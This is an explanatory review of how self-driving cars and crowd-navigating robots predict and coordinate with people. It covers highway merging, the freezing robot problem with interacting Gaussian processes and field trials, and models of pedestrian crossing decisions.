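# How autonomous vehicles and robots model people in order to coordinate with them safely

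## Robots among people: the task and the ways to learn it

Self-driving cars, delivery robots and factory robots move among people, and some, including robotaxis, are already in daily service. Each has to anticipate what people nearby will do when choosing its next movement. Those people respond to the machine, so a forecast of their movements depends partly on the movement it chooses. This makes the problem different from steering around a wall or predicting the flight of a ball.

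*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) simulates a merge on a three-lane road that illustrates most of the difficulty of human-robot interaction (HRI). An automated car is in the middle lane behind two trucks, which fill the middle and right lanes, and a person is driving up from behind in the left lane. The car can move left in front of the person, or let the person pass and merge behind. If the person would slow down on seeing the car move over, merging ahead is safe and saves time. If the person would hold their speed, merging ahead could end in hard braking or a crash. The right action therefore depends on what this driver would do if the car moved over.

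Drivers differ in whether they make room for a merging car. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2020) describes courteous merges, in which the surrounding drivers give way, and rude ones, in which they force the merging car to creep along beside the lane until a vehicle has passed. A few drivers change lanes to get out of the way. In *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations*, Holley, D'sa and colleagues (2024) counted 4,113 drivers at on-ramps in the United States and Germany who followed a merging vehicle for long enough to react to it, and 3.3 per cent of them changed lanes. According to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, traffic law forbids collisions but does not specify how drivers should cooperate or compete to create a gap.

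Position and speed almost determine who goes first in some of these encounters. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) had nine pairs of people drive on a collision course towards a point where two lanes merged, with neither driver having right of way. Each pair drove eleven starting arrangements ten times each. In five of the ten arrangements where the drivers' positions or speeds differed, the driver on the same side went first in every trial without a collision. When the drivers started level and at equal speed, each side went first nearly equally often. The participants saw the road from above and did not have to steer, so the exact proportions will not carry over to a motorway. Still, positions and speeds may be enough to predict the outcome when they clearly favour one driver, while in a balanced encounter it depends on how the two drivers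 respond to each other.

A machine can underestimate or overestimate how readily people will make way for it. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated merges in which the other drivers' readiness to yield varied from run to run. When the car had to squeeze into an occupied lane beside it, a planner that ignored its own movements when predicting those of other vehicles completed 37.5 per cent of the merges. A planner that estimated a range of responses to each movement the car might make completed 75 per cent. At an on-ramp, three planners with cruder estimates of those responses relied too much on the other driver giving way, and each crashed in three to five of 20 runs. The planner that estimated a range of responses had no crashes. Because the runs were few and the drivers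 simulated, the figures are a better guide to the direction of the errors than to their size.

### Crowds, teams and fluid coordination

The driver in the left lane is a stranger to the car and has somewhere else to be. So have the people on a busy pavement. Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, define movement through a crowd as many separate problems that people solve at the same time. Among the paths that hit nothing, each person picks the path p that minimises

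c(p) + λ · s(p, q)

Here c is a private cost, such as the time to the destination, and q denotes the paths the person expects the others to take. The term s is a social cost, such as walking too close to someone, and λ is its weight. Each person can see where the others are but doesn't know their destinations, costs or weights, and so has to guess them and keep correcting the guess. The same description applies to traffic, including the merging car.

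A robot that hands a mechanic a tool is part of a team, which Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, describe as people and machines that depend on each other's work and pursue a shared goal. On some jobs one partner must finish before the other can begin, while on others the two pass work back and forth. The robot needs to know who will do which part and when, but it doesn't have to guess its partner's ultimate goal, as it would with a stranger. According to *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human-Robot Coordination* (2025), members of a joint activity have to monitor and anticipate one another and also keep their own actions visible and predictable. Hughes and Habli sorted 53 experimental papers into five kinds of team, and they question whether findings from one kind hold for another.

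Avoiding collisions is the minimum in both settings. A delivery robot could usually avoid them by stopping whenever anyone came near, but it would make few deliveries. In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) say the robot should also reach its goal without making the encounter worse for the people around it, and should make it better if possible. For teams, the usual term is fluency, which *Evaluating Fluency* defines as "the coordinated meshing of joint activities" in a well-synchronised team. *Physical AI* (2026) reasonably distinguishes fluency from efficiency, since a pair can finish a job on time even if one partner is often left idle.

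Fluid coordination means little waiting, few needless stops and no surprises. Waiting is the easiest of these to time, and *HABIT* (2026), a dataset for robots that handle objects alongside people, includes a measure of the lag between a person finishing a step and the robot reaching the target of its next one. Needless stops can be dangerous as well as slow. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023) notes that a cautious but unnecessary halt at an intersection may cause a rear-end crash. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026), which draws on film of cleaning robots in a large European airport, discusses a "halting problem" in which a robot stops suddenly, the people near it stop too, and nobody can tell who should go first. Surprises can also lead to more surprises. When a robot fails to predict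 a walker's next step, it moves in a way the walker did not expect, the walker reacts unpredictably, and the two dodge back and forth in what Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe as a "reciprocal dance".

### Policies, rewards and plans

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. The merging car observes the position, speed and heading of both cars, and chooses an acceleration and a rate of turn. A reward is a number that scores what happens, and designers use it to specify the behaviour they want. Swamy and colleagues gave their car more reward for forward progress and less for coming close to the other car, straying towards the lane edges, leaving the road or running into the trucks. The car's task is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole manoeuvre.

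Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial. The program drives the simulated car, adds up the reward, adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high totals become more likely, and repeats this many thousands of times. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) liken its standard form to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which is to do more of what worked in the past and less of what did not. The method suits a world that stays the same, but they argue that it works less well among other learners, because the others change while the agent is still improving on its old experience, so the agent needs to predict what comes next.

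When a planning program has to choose what to do, it works out where each of several courses of action would lead and picks the one with the highest expected reward. In the simulated merge, the car plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action, observes what the person did and plans again. Crosato and colleagues separate decision-making, which chooses a manoeuvre such as a change to the left lane, from path-planning, which turns the manoeuvre into an exact trajectory. Both require a way to predict consequences, which on a shared road include what people do.

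Self-play is a way to supply partners for reinforcement learning. The other cars on the simulated road run copies of the policy being trained, so they improve as it does, and the designer needs neither human volunteers nor recordings of human driving. These partners may not behave like people, however.

### Three ways to deal with the driver behind

Engineers can account for the person in the left lane in three broad ways. In the formulas below, s is the present positions, speeds and headings of the two cars, r is the automated car's plan over the next moments, and h is the person's plan over the same period.

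In model-free learning, the car chooses its action directly from the situation s, using a policy π(s) trained by reinforcement learning. The policy takes the positions and speeds of the two cars and outputs an acceleration and a rate of turn, without forecasting what the person will do. If the car pulls out in front of the other, it does so because pulling out in similar situations earned reward during training. The car needs another driver to practise merging with, and using real people would risk crashes, so the designer provides a human proxy, a program or recording that stands in for a person. The designer's beliefs about people therefore still influence the policy through the proxy, even though they are not built into the policy directly.

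A black-box human model is a predictor of the person's actions, fitted to data with no assumption about why people act as they do. It takes in the recent movements of both cars, the present situation and a plan the car is considering, and it puts out the person's probable movements:

h = f(s, recent movements, r)

Swamy and colleagues used a small neural network for f and trained it on recorded encounters. The car's planner then searches for the movement r that earns the most reward, using f to predict the person's response h to each r it tries. Because f has no built-in theory of how drivers behave, it can fit any habit in the recordings, sensible or not. But it provides little basis for predicting how people would respond to a movement unlike any in the recordings, such as a much closer cut-in.

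A theory-of-mind model assumes that people have goals or beliefs and choose their actions because of them. The version in the merging study treats the person as another maximiser of reward. That reward is a weighted sum of features: distance from other cars, position in the lane, progress, smooth control and staying on the road. From recorded driving, a method named inverse reinforcement learning works backwards to the weights θ under which the driving would make sense. During the merge the model takes in the situation and the car's candidate plan, and it puts out the plan that would serve the person best:

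h = the plan that maximises W(s, h, r; θ)

where W is the person's total reward. A driver who values progress but dislikes being close to another bumper will, on this calculation, slow down a little for a car that moves over in good time. The black-box model could have produced the same forecast, but only from examples. The theory-of-mind model derives it from an assumption about motives.

This is a large assumption. To avoid an endless regress of "I think that you think that I think", Swamy and colleagues let the modelled person know the car's plan in advance, which no real driver does. They also say that no choice of weights will make the formula match real people, which means the model is misspecified. In their simulation, it still learned to merge from less data than either rival when its assumptions held. One of the main points in dispute is how much of that advantage remains when the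 assumptions are wrong.

### What a machine might have to represent

All three programs could make the same merge. A policy trained by trial and reward might hold the equivalent of "this driver will yield" somewhere in its parameters, and a program with an explicit forecast might predict wrongly. To compare the methods fairly, we have to set aside their names and ask which facts about people a machine must represent, in any form, to be safe and useful among them.

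Plenty of facts about people make no difference to what the machine should do. In an earlier version of Swamy and colleagues' task, an automated car tried to get the person ahead of it to move out of its lane. Most wrong forecasts also had the person moving over, so they still led to the correct plan, and the researchers redesigned the scene so that a good forecast would matter. In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem on nuPlan, a driving benchmark built from real-world logs. Among earlier planners that took account of other vehicles, the strongest predicted that each would continue at constant velocity, and richer predictions of people's reactions had not produced better driving. Distelzweig and colleagues blame the design of those systems and training data that contain far more lane keeping than negotiation. Their own planner, which predicts reactions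 to each intended manoeuvre, does better, but its gains are largest in interactive scenes, so an average score can barely reflect a real need to predict reactions.

Six candidates come up repeatedly in work on traffic, crowds and teams:

- Joint motion: the robot's path and the paths of the people around it fit together, each making room for the others.
- Decisions: people choose between distinct options, such as going first or giving way, on grounds that a machine could estimate.
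- Influence: what a person does next depends partly on what the robot does now.
- Conventions: some ways of coordinating, such as keeping to the right in a corridor, work only when everyone involved uses the same one.
- Timing: an action that helps a partner at one moment can hold the partner up a second earlier or later.
- Doubt about its own model: the machine's picture of a person may be wrong, and its choice of action should allow for that.

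## Why robots freeze in crowds, and how joint prediction helps

A robot that leaves joint motion out of its forecasts may be unable to move. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described the "freezing robot" problem, in which a planner finds every way forward unsafe once a crowd becomes complex enough. The robot then stands still or makes a long detour, even where a person could have walked straight through. Most earlier designs were prone to this. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every study before 2010 used a "predict-then-act" architecture, which forecasts where each person will go and then looks for a path through the remaining space.

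### How a planner rules out every path

The program takes each person's recent positions and extends them into the future, often at constant velocity. Real walkers speed up, slow down and turn, so the forecast for each one is a region that widens with time. The planner scores the robot's possible paths by their length and their risk of collision. The robot takes the first step along the cheapest path and then plans again. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, defines the score of a robot path r, in slightly simplified notation, as

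J(r) = the average of c(r, h₁, …, hₙ) over the forecast p(h₁, …, hₙ | z)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the paths of the n people, z is everything the robot has observed so far, and c is the cost of the robot's path given theirs. The forecast stays the same whichever robot path r the planner evaluates.

Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot, with 3 m of clear space between them. The standard deviation of each forecast, a measure of its spread, starts at zero and grows by 0.3 m a second. The robot is 0.6 m wide and keeps two standard deviations clear of both people. After t seconds, the space left for it is

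3 − 2 × (2 × 0.3t) = 3 − 1.2t metres

That leaves a gap of 1.8 m after one second and 0.6 m after two, which is the width of the robot. If the robot needs more than two seconds to reach the gap, the planner finds no path between the two people. But the gap is currently five times as wide as the robot, and if the people did drift together, they would probably make room when they saw the robot coming.

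### Why better individual forecasts are not enough

The growing spread in the forecast looks like the cause of the freezing, so several research groups tried to limit it. Some built more detailed models of how a person walks. Others held the spread constant because they expected new observations to keep correcting the forecast. Either approach could keep the 3 m gap open.

If the same two people are 0.5 m apart, the robot is too wide to pass between them, even when the planner has a perfect forecast of where they are heading and the spread is zero. It has to go round them, and in a room full of such pairs there may be no way round.

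Trautman's proof generalises this example. If the planner knows everyone's path in advance, the average in J(r) reduces to a single value, the cost of steering between fixed paths. As more people enter a room of fixed size, their paths fill the floor and the cost of even the best robot path grows without limit. Uncertainty about those paths cannot lower the cost, because it spreads each person's predicted position over more of the floor.

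The proof applies to crowds above some density, and in a sparse crowd good individual forecasts may be enough. In the proof, "perfect" means only that the planner knows where people will go, and it treats those paths as fixed whatever the robot does. With a forecast that included people's reactions to the robot, the planner could find the opening.

### Three forms of forecast

Trautman compares three ways to write the forecast, where h is all the people's paths together. The independent forecast, p(h | z), leaves the robot out, so in effect people always have priority. The conditional forecast, p(h | z, r), predicts what people will do if the robot takes path r. Trautman thinks this assumes everyone will give way to whatever path the robot picks, and rejects it because it would make the robot obnoxious and potentially dangerous.

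That objection applies to the assumption that people will yield, not to conditional forecasts, which can also include people who refuse. Mustafa and colleagues' merging planner, for instance, allowed for a range of responses.

Trautman recommends the joint forecast, p(r, h | z), which treats the robot as one more walker and predicts all the paths together, with each walker making room for the others. The robot starts by expecting people to cooperate, but it can revise that expectation based on what it observes. If a person keeps walking straight at the robot, the evidence that they won't yield builds up as the two get closer, and the robot steers round them.

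### Interacting Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, in this case the paths a person might take. Trautman fitted one to recordings of people walking, so smooth, nearly straight paths are the most probable. Each new observation of a person narrows the distribution. The program can also treat a likely destination, such as a food counter, as a future observation of the person. The robot has its own Gaussian process, tied to its goal.

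Up to this point the walkers are still independent. Interacting Gaussian processes link them by multiplying the separate distributions together with an interaction term, ψ:

p(r, h₁, …, hₙ | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(r, h₁, …, hₙ) · p(r | z) · p(h₁ | z) · … · p(hₙ | z)

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The term ψ is itself a product, with one factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

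1 − α · exp(−d² / 2w²)

In this factor, d is the distance between the two walkers, w sets the safety margin, and α sets how strongly the walkers avoid each other. Trautman chose values of α between 0.9 and 0.99. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two walkers are on the same spot, 0.40 when they are w apart, and 0.99 when they are 3w apart. A set of paths in which two walkers collide therefore becomes very improbable.

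To choose a movement, the program draws one possible path for each walker, including the robot, and uses ψ to weight the combination. It repeats this many times, and the robot takes the first step of its own path in the best combination. In the 3 m gap example, a combination gets a high weight if the two people keep apart and the robot passes between them. The spread in each person's possible paths, which closed the gap in the independent forecast, now represents ways people could make room. *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020) therefore calls this spread a person's "flexibility".

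Trautman first tried the method on video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In each of ten scenes, the planner had the same start and goal as a real pedestrian walking through a crowd. The joint planner's path was no longer than the pedestrian's in eight scenes, while an independent planner's path was longer in nine. The people in the video had made room for the real pedestrian and could not react to the robot. The joint planner correctly predicted an opening, but the recordings could not show whether people would make room for a robot.

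### The cafeteria study

Trautman therefore took a robot into a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) at lunchtime. Diners had overlooked a smaller version of the robot, so Trautman gave it roughly the bulk of a human torso, a sun hat and a tablet computer for a face. It had to drive 6 m across a floor surrounded by food counters, at no more than 0.3 m a second. Signs warned diners about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave around it. Ceiling cameras tracked the diners, and the joint planners forecast the movements of the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Crowd density reached about one person per square metre, which in that hall meant shoulder to shoulder.

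Over about three months he ran the robot 488 times, using five ways of controlling it. He followed it on every run. If it came within a metre of a person or a wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding the collision, he stopped it and counted the run as unsafe.

| Controller | Treatment of people | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent planner | Several possible destinations each, no reaction to the robot | 126 | 63% |
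| Joint planner, simple version | One destination each, mutual avoidance | 89 | 28% |
| Joint planner, full version | Several possible destinations each, mutual avoidance | 108 | 19% |
| Reactive planner | Forecast of half a second; the robot changes only its speed | 80 | Not given |
| Human teleoperators | Own judgement | 85 | None, by definition |

The simple joint planner predicted individuals less accurately than the independent planner but was still much safer. This is the study's best evidence that modeling mutual avoidance mattered more than predicting each person accurately. The independent planner often crept along the walls to avoid the crowd, but its steering was too imprecise to do that safely.

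The overall percentages overstate the joint planners' safety, however, because those planners met fewer of the densest crowds. Reweighting their results to the mix of densities that the independent planner faced gives unsafe shares of roughly 42 per cent for the simple version and 32 per cent for the full one. Trautman also designed the method, ran the trials and decided when to stop the robot, and he acknowledges that his presence beside it probably affected the crowd. The finding that the joint planners were safer is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much safer they were.

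Travel times come only from completed runs. The independent planner's times were fairly short, mainly because it finished when the crowd happened to leave an opening. The reactive planner barely moved in dense crowds and completed no run at an average density above 0.55 people per square metre.

At most densities, the full joint planner was nearly as fast as the six human teleoperators. The thesis describes its performance as comparable with theirs at densities near one person per square metre, while the journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), gives the density as 0.8. But all five of the full planner's runs in the two densest groups were unsafe.

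### Planners since the cafeteria study

Freezing is still an open problem. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 works, lists it among the challenges for robots that move among people. *TASC* (2026) still attributes it to planners that do not model how people make room.

One difficulty is that searching a joint forecast takes a lot of computation. If each of five people can step in any of eight directions, there are 8⁵⁰ combinations over ten steps, and few of them contain the cooperation that the robot needs. Trautman and Patel tested a planner that drew 100,000 combinations at random on 181 short journeys through recorded crowds. On 62 per cent of the journeys, its path was more than a quarter longer than the real pedestrian's, so it still behaved like a frozen robot despite having a joint forecast.

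Their improved method starts from the individual forecasts and adjusts all the paths together, which takes about 0.2 seconds. It made such detours in only 1 per cent of journeys. In 5 per cent of journeys, it came closer to someone than any two recorded pedestrians had come to each other, compared with 17 per cent for the random search.

SARL, a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, also came too close to people in 17 per cent of those journeys, although its developers had reported no collisions. Trautman and Patel blame simulated people who give way too easily. When they retrained the policy in several simulated crowds, reducing one kind of failure tended to increase another. Training in a dense corridor produced freezing and long detours, while training in a sparse corridor produced unsafe approaches. The results for their own planner also come from recordings of people,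 who could not react to it.

#### Solving for reactions inside the plan

*SICNav* (2023) places a prediction of each person's reaction inside the robot's own planning problem. The robot looks for the cheapest sequence of movements, subject to this condition for every modelled person:

v = the velocity closest to the one the person wants, among those that avoid a collision

Each person's allowed velocities depend on where the robot is, so the robot's plan changes how that person is predicted to react. Solving a separate problem for every person at every step would be slow. *SICNav* replaces each problem with the equations that its solution must satisfy, so a single solver can find the robot's plan and the people's reactions together.

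In *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025) drove a robot with this planner for 6.73 km around a university campus in Munich, among people who were free to react to it. Operators took over 49 times, or about once every 137 m. More than half of the takeovers came on pavements, where the robot could not detect downward steps and sometimes tried to drive off the edge. On average, it detected only two or three people at a time. To keep the calculation fast enough, it modelled the reactions of only the two people likely to collide with it soonest and treated everyone else as a stationary obstacle. The trial shows that the calculation can run on a moving robot, but it provides little evidence about freezing in dense crowds, because few people were nearby and no other planner was tested for comparison.

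#### Following the flow

People in a dense crowd often make progress by walking behind others who are going their way, and *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot to do the same. A learned policy picks a point for the robot to head towards, and a short-range planner steers it there while keeping clear of people, assuming that they will continue at constant velocity. In training, the policy is rewarded for reaching the goal, getting closer to it, and matching a nearby group in speed, direction and position.

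The results depend heavily on whether the people in the test can react:

| Method | Success, simulated people who react | Success, replayed people who do not | Collisions, replayed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | 100% | 88% | 12% |
| Same planner without the follow point | 98% | 76% | 9% |
| CrowdAttn, a learned policy | 100% | 55% | 44% |
| SARL | 78% | 24% | 71% |

These figures come from 500 test journeys based on real pedestrian recordings. None of the four methods had a collision when the simulated people reacted, so the two learned policies seem to have relied on others to get out of the way. When people's recorded movements were replayed instead, the follow point cut the share of time steps in which the robot stood still from 5.6 to 0.1 per cent but slightly raised collisions. Replay is biased too, since real people would have avoided some of those collisions.

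HiCrowd's planner contains no joint forecast. The robot joins a stream of people who are already moving and lets those in front negotiate the space. Zhu and colleagues also trained a version with no reward for following, which learned more slowly but eventually followed crowds too. A learned policy can therefore acquire at least one useful form of joint motion without a built-in model of people.

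Zhu and colleagues saw no collisions or freezing in 20 trials in a busy science museum, where the robot often had to get around about ten people. But the area was wide and open, and the robot moved only while a supervisor held its handle, so visitors were making room for a person as well as a machine. The researchers also did not test any other planner in the same crowd.

Live evidence of this kind is uncommon. *CoCoNav* (2026), which adds statistical error margins to its forecasts, compares planners in ten simulated trials per setting, and *TASC* includes tests with a physical robot and virtual pedestrians. *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments* (Bernagozzi, Street and colleagues, 2026) has the robot choose a route that avoids expected crowds, and tests this method on recordings from a shopping mall and in a simulated museum.

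### When people do not make room

Joint prediction depends on people doing their share of the avoiding. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, with 80 participants in Michigan and Toulouse. Pairs of participants built towers from coloured blocks at tables around a 3.5 m by 3.5 m floor while a robot crossed it at up to 0.3 m a second. The researchers kept the robot's planner the same and changed only how it forecast people's movements. One version ignored people, another assumed they would stand still, and a third assumed they would keep a constant velocity. The other two used joint forecasts. One was a neural network trained on recorded pedestrians, and the other was CoHAN, which plans the paths of the robot and the people together and assumes both will cooperate equally.

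Neither joint forecast clearly increased the combined output of people and robot, and both did worse on that measure than the version that ignored people. But with the neural network, participants reported less discomfort than with the robot that ignored them, and moved more smoothly than with the versions that assumed people would stand still or move at constant velocity. More accurate forecasts did not bring higher output either. The usual measure of accuracy, the average distance between predicted and actual positions, can hide the errors that matter. For example, if a forecast underestimates someone's speed, the robot may try to pass in front of them and block their way.

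Stratton and colleagues also scored how far the robot and the people each moved to avoid a coming collision. The robot did more than the people at both sites. In Michigan, where the robot was small, people's average score was slightly below zero, so on balance they moved further into its way. In Toulouse, where the robot was about nine times as heavy, their score was slightly above zero. CoHAN relies on cooperation, so it should do better where people cooperate more. Its average error was indeed lower in Toulouse (0.95 m) than in Michigan (1.51 m), although the sites differed in more than the size of the robot.

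The experiment did not recreate the packed cafeteria in which the independent planner failed, because two people on a small floor can step around a slow robot. It is still evidence against assuming that people will cooperate with a robot as much as it cooperates with them. A planner needs to estimate how much room each person is likely to make. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) proposes a planner that infers how cooperative each pedestrian is and adjusts how far ahead the robot plans.

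## Models of how pedestrians and drivers decide

How much room a person makes for a vehicle is partly a decision. A pedestrian at the kerb who sees a car coming can cross in front of it or wait for it to pass. The choice depends heavily on the time gap, which is the number of seconds the car would take to arrive at its present speed. Wang (2026), in *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Leeds, lists four habits of real pedestrians that a model of this decision should reproduce:

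- They cross more often when the time gap is longer.
- For the same time gap, they cross more often in front of a faster car, which is further away.
- When a nearby car is braking to let them cross, they start sooner if it approached slowly.
- They also start sooner if the braking car stops further from the crossing.

Some models of the decision assume nothing about the pedestrian's mind, while others specify goals, eyesight and the effort of walking.

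### Neural trajectory predictors

A neural trajectory predictor is a black-box human model that forecasts paths. It takes in the last few seconds of everyone's positions, often with a map or camera images. Training adjusts the network's parameters φ so that its forecast f comes as close as possible to what the recorded people did next:

φ = the parameters that minimise the average of ‖f(past; φ) − recorded future‖²

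For the pedestrian at the kerb, such a network might give a 70 per cent probability to a path across the road and 30 per cent to a path that stops at the edge. Its designers don't program in the concept of a time gap, but if people in the recordings crossed more often in longer gaps, its forecasts should show the same pattern.

With enough data, few methods forecast ordinary movement better than these networks. Prédhumeau, Mancheva and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Agent-Based Modeling for Predicting Pedestrian Trajectories Around an Autonomous Vehicle* that the networks have outperformed models written by experts, although their own model is expert-written. But recordings of pedestrians negotiating with cars in open shared spaces are rare, and most datasets contain few dangerous encounters, so the networks have the fewest examples of the situations where accurate forecasts matter most.

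In Wang's thesis, a small network trained on very little data learned to imitate the pedestrians and drivers in a set of real encounters, and then controlled both in simulation. In one encounter, its car braked to a halt after it had already passed the crossing. In another, the car stopped for a pedestrian who had already reached the other side. These errors show that a network can copy braking without learning its purpose. Because the network had so little data, they are weak evidence of how often a predictor trained on a large driving dataset would fail.

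### Social forces

The social force model, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár introduced in 1995, treats a walker as a particle that psychological forces push and pull. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, write the total force on a pedestrian as a sum:

m · a = f(destination) + Σ f(other people) + Σ f(walls and obstacles)

In a social force model, a destination attracts the pedestrian, while other people and walls repel them. The model adds up these forces and divides the total by the pedestrian's notional mass to get an acceleration, repeating the calculation many times a second to trace out a path. Its inputs are positions, velocities, a destination and a preferred walking speed. Its only assumption about the mind is that people want to get somewhere without coming too close to anything on the way.

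This is enough to produce realistic streams of people, and Jafari and colleagues call the model the dominant tool for simulating crowds. They also used it to steer a robot, hoping people would feel comfortable near one that moved as they do. Pedestrians rated a version based on the time left before a collision as more comfortable than the standard one, although the robot moved more slowly, but they preferred a remote-controlled robot to both.

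The model does worse at the kerb, where a pedestrian has to either cross or wait. When the destination pulls the pedestrian forward and the car pushes back, the model produces a compromise, such as a slow drift or a curve away from the car. According to Prédhumeau and colleagues, people whose path crosses a car's usually change speed rather than direction. Some hurry or run, others stop, and a few hesitate and step back. A force model that other researchers had adapted to include cars made pedestrians swerve too much when the car came from the side, and too little when it came from in front or behind.

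Prédhumeau and colleagues used a social force model for distant encounters and a separate decision model for pedestrians in conflict with the car. The combination predicted pedestrians' paths better than the social force model alone and also worked on new recordings from a car's own sensors.

### Noisy rational choice

A noisy rational choice model starts from a list of options and a value V for each. People usually take the better option but sometimes take the worse one, and the probability of an option rises exponentially with its value:

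P(cross) = exp(βV(cross)) / [exp(βV(cross)) + exp(βV(wait))]

The number β sets how consistently the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 both options are equally likely, and as β grows the person becomes almost certain to choose the better one. The probability depends only on the difference between the two values, so the formula is the same as the logistic regression that traffic researchers fit to crossing data.

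Wang's second experiment provides a realistic slope for it. People in a virtual-reality laboratory walked across a road between two approaching cars, and each extra second between the cars added about 3.09 to β[V(cross) − V(wait)]. Suppose that a pedestrian finds crossing and waiting equally attractive when the gap is 4 seconds. The difference is then 3.09 × (gap − 4), which gives

- for a 3-second gap, P(cross) = 1 / (1 + e^3.09) ≈ 4 per cent
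- for a 5-second gap, P(cross) = 1 / (1 + e^−3.09) ≈ 96 per cent

A more cautious pedestrian, with a balance point of 5 seconds, would cross half the time in the 5-second gap and almost never in the 3-second one. A car that predicts from the gap alone could be badly wrong about either pedestrian.

The formula also applies to a driver deciding whether to give way. Crosato and colleagues report that drivers' braking for pedestrians depends on the time to collision, the driver's speed, the pedestrian's position and whether the driver thinks the pedestrian intends to cross. In the formula, the value of yielding can depend on all of these.

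These models predict well which gaps people accept. But if the value depends on the time gap alone, the model cannot explain why people cross more often in front of faster cars. Researchers have added speed, distance or looming, the growth of the car's image on the retina as it approaches. The basic formula also does not predict when the pedestrian will start. Someone who hesitates for two seconds before taking a five-second gap has only three seconds left, but the formula does not distinguish this from setting off at once.

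#### Recovering the values from behaviour

The values have to come from somewhere, and inverse reinforcement learning, which Swamy and colleagues used for the merging driver, can supply them. Camara, Bellotto and colleagues (2021), in *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II*, describe a widely used version, known as maximum entropy, in which the probability of a path falls exponentially as its weighted cost rises:

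P(path) ∝ exp(−θ · features of the path)

For a crossing, the features might be waiting time, closeness to the car and distance walked. The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights θ and calculates the total they predict for each feature. If the recorded people waited less than predicted, for example, it increases the penalty for waiting. It keeps adjusting the weights until the predicted totals match the recorded ones.

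The same formula can help to infer where someone is going. Using Bayes' rule, the program compares how probable the path so far would be for each possible destination:

P(destination | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | destination) × P(destination)

The last term comes from the routes of earlier walkers or, where there are none, from features such as doors. When a pedestrian who has not yet reached the kerb turns towards a shop across the road, the estimated probability that they will cross rises.

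Inverse reinforcement learning can mistake an error for a preference. Suppose a pedestrian misjudges a car's speed at dusk and steps out too late. An algorithm that assumes the pedestrian judged the speed correctly will infer that this person doesn't much mind being close to cars, and it will predict the same risk-taking at noon. To avoid this, the algorithm has to model what the pedestrian perceived as well as what they wanted.

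### Evidence accumulation

Evidence accumulation models describe how a decision develops over time. The pedestrian keeps a running total x of the evidence that crossing is safe, and starts to walk when it reaches a boundary:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + drift × Δt + noise

The drift is the strength of the evidence at each moment, which the model calculates from what the pedestrian can see, such as the car's distance, speed or looming. A higher boundary represents a more cautious person. In versions with a second boundary for deciding to wait, the starting point can represent a bias towards crossing or waiting.

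Suppose the boundary is 1 and a 5-second gap gives a drift of 1 per second. The pedestrian starts crossing after one second on average, four seconds before the car arrives. If a 3-second gap gives a drift of 0.3 per second, reaching the boundary takes 3.3 seconds on average, and by then the car has passed. Because of the noise, some people will still cross in the shorter gap, and some will hesitate in the longer one.

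The drift can also change as the car brakes, which helps explain why people tend to cross either well before a yielding car slows down or once it has clearly slowed. Crosato and colleagues note that early braking helps pedestrians understand a car's intention sooner, as the model predicts.

*Knowing When to Move* (2026) reviews 28 publications that apply these models to traffic. In 27 of them, at least one model ties the drift to perceptual information or to the movement of vehicles. Only one publication goes beyond the standard assumptions about the noise, by letting mental workload affect it.

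These models predict the timing of a decision well in simple scenes, but the designer has to specify what counts as evidence in each new scene. *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (2023), for example, had to add a decision strategy for people facing a stream of cars. Even with one car, an accumulation model that other researchers fitted to data from Wang's first experiment did not reproduce people's tendency to start crossing sooner when a yielding car approaches slowly. The model also used the same parameters for every participant.

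### Computational rationality

Computational rationality assumes that people behave as well as they can, given the limits of their eyes, minds and bodies. Wang's models specify what a pedestrian wants and what limits apply, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy under those limits. The models use human data only to fit a few parameters, such as how blurred each person's vision is, and not to train the policy.

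In the first model, the simulated pedestrian sees the car's position with an error that grows with distance. It combines successive glimpses using a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an object from noisy measurements. A collision scores −20, and a safe crossing scores

20 − 0.01t − c/τ

where t is the time taken, τ is the estimated time until the car arrives, and c is the pedestrian's dislike of a looming car. Wang fitted two numbers to each person, the visual noise and c.

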